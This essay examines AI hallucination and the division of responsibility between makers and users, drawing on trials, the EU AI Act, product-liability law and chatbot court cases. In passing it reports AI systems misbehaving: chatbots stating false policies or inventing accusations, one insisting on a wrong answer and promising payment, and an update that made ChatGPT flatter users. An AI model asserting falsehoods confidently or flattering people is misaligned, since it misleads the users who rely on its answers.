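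*Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on language models and missing legal authority, reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings by someone who had taken legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. A respected name on the software may give users false reassurance.

### Good models and poor results

A more accurate model doesn't always help its users make better decisions. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%. Blanchard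 and colleagues note that these people did no better than those who used their ordinary resources, such as a web search.

When talking to the models, people often left out symptoms, and when a model listed several possible conditions, they didn't always pick the right one. A lower hallucination rate would not have solved either problem. The models were from 2024, and a model that asked about missing symptoms might do much better. But its maker could find out only by testing it with real users, because tests of the 2024 models without users would have suggested that they were nearly ready.

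Users may also check less as errors become rarer, since a long run of good answers makes checking seem pointless. If e is the share of answers that are wrong, s the share that users check and d the chance that a check finds an error, the share of answers with an undetected error is

e × (1 − s × d)

The table applies this to three invented models, assuming that people choose at random which answers to check:

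| Answers that are wrong | Answers checked | Undetected errors if checks find all errors | Undetected errors if checks find half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 80% | 2% | 6% |
| 3% | 20% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| 1% | None | 1% | 1% |

If checks catch every error, replacing the worst model with the middle one slightly increases the number of errors that get through, because the drop in checking outweighs the improvement in the model. The best model still lets the fewest errors through, even though nobody checks its output. If checks catch only half of the errors, each better model lets fewer through than the one before. Imperfect checks are the more realistic assumption, given how many errors people missed in the trials.

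The shares can mislead if people use a better model for more of their work. An office that takes 1,000 answers from the worst model and catches every error in the 80% it checks lets 20 errors through. If it takes 5,000 answers from the best model and checks none, it lets 50 through, and some may be in serious work that it would never have given the older model.

Software that shows users which answers to check can do better than either. Suppose the middle model marks the 20% of its answers that are most doubtful, and these contain two-thirds of its errors. If users check only the marked answers and find every error in them, 1% of all answers will contain an undetected error instead of 2.4%, for the same amount of work.

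## Dividing responsibility between makers and users

Even when software marks doubtful answers, users still have to check them. Long before chatbots existed, engineers had to decide how much they could leave to users, and lawmakers and courts now have to make the same decision about AI.

### Design first, warnings last

Safety engineers first try to remove a hazard, for example by designing a machine without an exposed blade. If they can't, they put a guard over the blade. They rely on warnings and training only for the danger that remains.

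Arithmetic alone doesn't explain this order. If e is how often a hazard arises, g the share of cases that a guard stops, and w the share of the remaining cases that warned users avoid, harm occurs at a rate of

e × (1 − g) × (1 − w)

Halving any of these factors halves the harm. But a guard can be tested before the machine is sold, and it protects a tired worker as well as an alert one. A warning has to work on every user, every time. A worker who reaches past a blade 20 times a day, 250 days a year, and remembers the warning 99.9% of the time will still forget it about five times a year.

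The European Union's AI Act follows the engineers' order for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires makers first to reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible". They must then control the risks they can't eliminate, and finally provide information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system. Makers must also consider how much knowledge and training those organisations are likely to have.

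These duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU has moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. Even after those dates, the duties generally won't cover an ordinary chatbot that helps someone draft a letter or choose a savings account, because it generally isn't a high-risk system.

American product-liability law used to give warnings more weight. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts often follow. The Second Restatement, from 1965, let a seller assume that people would read and obey a warning, and did not consider a product defective if it was safe for anyone who did. The Third, from 1998, dropped this approach. Under a comment to its section 2, a maker that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so instead of leaving a significant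 part of that risk to a warning.

FindLaw describes an appeal in the District of Columbia over a machine with a sign telling people to keep ten feet away. The court held that warnings do not "immunize a manufacturer" from liability for a defective design, and upheld a $16.7 million award. It is less clear how far this reasoning extends to chatbots, because the Restatement's drafters mainly had physical goods in mind and a court may not regard a chatbot's answer as a product.

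### Rules that rely on users

Article 4 of the AI Act concerns AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and understand its risks. It covers organisations of any size that supply AI, including chatbots, or use it at work. The original version told them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints this alongside the new wording, which requires measures "to support the development of AI literacy". Organisations don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The weaker version took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

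An employer can therefore comply without showing that its staff learned anything. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that employers don't need certificates or a standard course, but recommends that they keep records of what they did. It adds that poor AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. Before the amendment, the European Commission warned, in answers quoted by the law firm Sidley, that asking staff to read a system's instructions "might be ineffective and insufficient". A longer course may be insufficient too, since doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT's advice was wrong.

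Article 50 requires that people be able to find out when they are dealing with AI, and that makers mark AI-generated text, images and sound in a form that software can read. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the deadline for marking as 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before 2 August. The mark shows that a text came from AI, but it doesn't help users tell correct answers from invented ones because, like a general warning, it appears on both.

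Professional rules go furthest in holding the user responsible. Blanchard and colleagues point out that when courts penalise lawyers for citing invented cases, they treat the citations as a lawyer's professional failure to check them, not as an excusable error by the tool. This makes sense for lawyers. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes, knows what the document is for, and charges for her judgement, while her client usually can't check her work. But the penalty falls on her alone, so it gives the chatbot's maker little reason to improve the product.

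### Who answers for a chatbot's false statement

An airline passenger has less reason than a lawyer to think he must check what he reads. On the day his grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, Jake Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to the real policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within the 90 days. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline didn't pay the refund.

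In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, tribunal member Christopher Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had in effect argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should have to double-check one part of its website against another.

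Rivers found it reasonable to trust the chatbot even though the correct policy was one click away. The case doesn't show whether a disclaimer would have protected the airline. Air Canada referred to its contract terms but never submitted them, so Rivers could not consider them as a defence.

Disclaimers helped OpenAI win a defamation case in Georgia in May 2025. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation of embezzlement against the radio host Mark Walters, who sued OpenAI. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have believed the accusation. Riehl had seen repeated disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. According to the ABA Journal, he found out within about an hour and a half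 that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

That reasoning protects OpenAI best when the reader is already sceptical. Someone who has never noticed a chatbot make a mistake might well believe and repeat such an accusation. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, also notes that the court gave three independent reasons for its decision, so OpenAI could have won without the disclaimers.

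In China, a user sued the maker of a chatbot that had given a wrong answer, insisted it was right and promised to pay ¥100,000 if it was mistaken. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim around the end of 2025. Song and Wang explain that the maker had met its duty of care, partly by reminding users that answers might be inaccurate and partly by using common industry methods to improve accuracy. Neither side appealed, according to the law firm Gowling WLG.

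Google fared worse in Munich. Its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked a German publisher to subscription scams run by unrelated companies. The publisher complained on 2 February 2026, but a search eight days later still produced similar text. In May the regional court, LG München I (2026), barred Google from repeating most of the claims. Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that people remain liable for a false statement even if readers could find the truth through further research. It added that an overview would be much less useful if users had to check every link. Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reported in June that Google would appeal.

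| Case | False statement | Warning to users | Company held responsible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air Canada | A refund rule | None in evidence | Yes |
| OpenAI, Georgia | An accusation of embezzlement | Repeated | No |
| Chatbot maker, Hangzhou | A wrong answer and a promise to pay | Yes | No |
| Google, Munich | Claims about scams | None in the overview | Yes, by interim order |

The companies won both cases in which they had warned users and lost both in which no warning was at issue. But four cases from four legal systems can't show that the warnings decided the outcomes. The Munich court relied mainly on the fact that Google's system had composed a new statement that appeared on none of the linked pages.

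Courts within one country also disagree. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes a Berlin decision, issued days after the Munich one, that rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search summaries. The Berlin court thought users understood the summaries to come from other websites. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* lists rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that are closer to Munich's. Vetrugno expects Germany's Federal Court of Justice to take up the question in an appeal from Hamm.

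As long as some courts give weight to disclaimers, makers have a reason to display them, even if the disclaimers don't lead users to check more answers. So the fact that a maker has displayed a disclaimer for years is not evidence that the maker thinks it changes user behaviour.

### The case for educating users

A law firm can warn its staff about a new failure the day it hears of it, while correcting a model can take months and may not eliminate the failure. Some failures have no known remedy. Developers can make hallucination rarer, but nobody has built a general chatbot that never hallucinates, so somebody has to catch the remaining errors. People can also avoid a danger without understanding its cause, as parents did when they stopped giving aspirin to children with flu.

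A good habit also works with every tool, whereas a correction to one model doesn't help people who use another. A lawyer who looks up all her citations is protected whichever chatbot she uses, including an old model that its maker no longer updates. She will also catch a colleague's mistakes.

Educating users leaves the decision with the person who knows what the answer is for. The maker can't tell whether a question about a drug comes from a pharmacist or someone writing a quiz, so any single level of caution will be wrong for one of them. Product law gives some weight to this argument. The legal scholar Ausness describes personal autonomy and consumer choice as interests that may sometimes outweigh safety.

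Changing the product can cause other problems. The models that most often answer that they don't know in Artificial Analysis' test also give fewer right answers, and one update to GPT-4o led ChatGPT to flatter its users. Grünecker warns that if makers had to answer for every AI summary as their own statement, they might restrict their systems too much. A refusal can also do harm, for example to a patient who can't get an appointment and has nobody else to ask.

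Many people accept that users share responsibility for dealing with AI's risks. Participants in a survey by Li and colleagues called on users and the public to act, as well as governments and companies. Li and colleagues also cite a survey in which American adults assigned significantly more responsibility to governments and individuals than to corporations. But people who accept responsibility for checking AI's answers may still not check them.

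Users would still need education even if models were much better. For example, people who leave out symptoms when they ask a chatbot for medical advice could learn to describe them fully.

### The case for fixing the product first

A change to the product reaches every user at once. Suppose a citation checker costs $2 million to build, and an hour's lesson costs $200 of each lawyer's time. Teaching 100,000 lawyers would cost $20 million. The checker also needs maintenance, but firms have to repeat the lesson as people forget it or new lawyers join.

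Education may also miss the people who need it most. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which consumers who knew less about AI were more receptive to it because they were more likely to see it as magical. These users may also check AI's output least, though nobody has yet studied receptivity and reliance together. The same review cites workplace evidence which suggests that even specialists may find it hard to identify the tasks AI will do badly.

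Makers can find failures that a user can't see in a single answer. They can run thousands of test questions with known answers and compare complaints from many customers. They can also use semantic entropy, a way of detecting likely hallucinations without looking anything up. Software asks the model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. If p is the share of answers in each group, semantic entropy is

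−Σ p log₂ p

Ten answers with the same meaning score 0, and ten answers split evenly among five meanings score about 2.3. A high score suggests that the model is guessing. Users could ask every question ten times themselves, but few would. The method misses errors that the model makes consistently, so a score of 0 doesn't mean that an answer is right.

Warnings are so cheap that makers can easily add too many, even if each one looks worthwhile on its own. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* explains that leaving out a warning can seem negligent if the warning would have prevented even a few injuries, but too many warnings may confuse people or make them stop paying attention.

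Publicity might reduce a maker's duty to warn. Ausness notes that American law doesn't require makers to warn of hazards that the average consumer should know about. A chatbot maker could argue that, after years of news stories, everyone should know about hallucination. Under the Third Restatement, the maker might still have to adopt a safer design, but only if courts treated the chatbot as a product.

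Makers can also weaken their own warnings by advertising the same chatbot as reliable or expert. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission began a campaign against deceptive claims about AI. Blanchard and colleagues cite DoNotPay, which had to pay $193,000 for claiming without evidence that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer. Another company, Evolv, sold an AI scanner as a weapons detector although it had failed to detect handguns.

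Those companies got into trouble for misleading claims, so the cases don't show that accurate advertising makes users less careful. A trial could test whether it does by giving everyone the same chatbot and disclaimer, showing an accurate advertisement to a random half of them beforehand, and recording how many answers each group checked. If the groups checked equally often, regulators would have less reason to worry about accurate advertising.

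### When the maker can't foresee every use

A saw has one main purpose, so its maker can predict most accidents. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to perform a wide range of tasks. Nobody can list all the uses of such a model in advance, and people want opposite things from it. For example, a novelist may want it to invent a court case, which is what a lawyer fears it will do.

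The argument that education covers every failure is weaker for uses that makers can't foresee. A maker can't write a specific warning about such a use, only a general one that any answer may be wrong, and general warnings have had weak and mixed effects in trials. The habits that carry over best between tools tend to be routines for a familiar task, such as looking up citations, and someone has to identify the task before teaching the routine.

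A maker can train a model to admit ignorance, or connect it to a search engine, without knowing who will ask what. These changes should help the lawyer, the saver and the pharmacist, though not equally. Other fixes, such as a citation checker, are worth building only for common tasks. If 50 historians use a chatbot to read old land registers, teaching them at $200 each would cost $10,000, so spending $2 million on a special fix would make no sense. For rare uses, education may be the only affordable measure.

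The argument that users should be free to choose is stronger for a general-purpose model than for a saw, because the stakes vary so much from one question to the next. But users can choose well only if they know how likely an error is. A maker that shows a confidence level for each answer gives them more choice than one that puts the same notice under every answer, so respect for users' autonomy is also a reason to change the product.

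News of a failure can give the maker a reason to act even if users ignore it, because the maker can then foresee similar failures. In 2022, a maker might not have expected lawyers to file invented cases, but it could hardly have overlooked the possibility after the Avianca judgment in June 2023. Article 9 requires makers of high-risk systems to keep reviewing risks using data from actual use. The judges in Munich likewise thought that Google could at least have compared the overview with its sources after the publisher complained.

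Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose includes the uses its maker describes in promotional and sales material, as well as in the instructions. A company that promotes a system for screening job applicants can't avoid responsibility for that use by calling the system general-purpose in the small print. The definition matters less for ordinary chatbots, because the duties in Article 9 cover only high-risk systems.

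Another company that knows the task well often stands between the model's maker and the user. An airline that builds a customer-service chatbot on a general-purpose model knows its own rules and knows that passengers will ask about refunds. The model's maker can't check every airline's policy, and a grieving passenger shouldn't have to. Before release, the airline can ask the chatbot the hundred most common questions and compare the answers with its policy, then repeat the test whenever the model or the policy changes.
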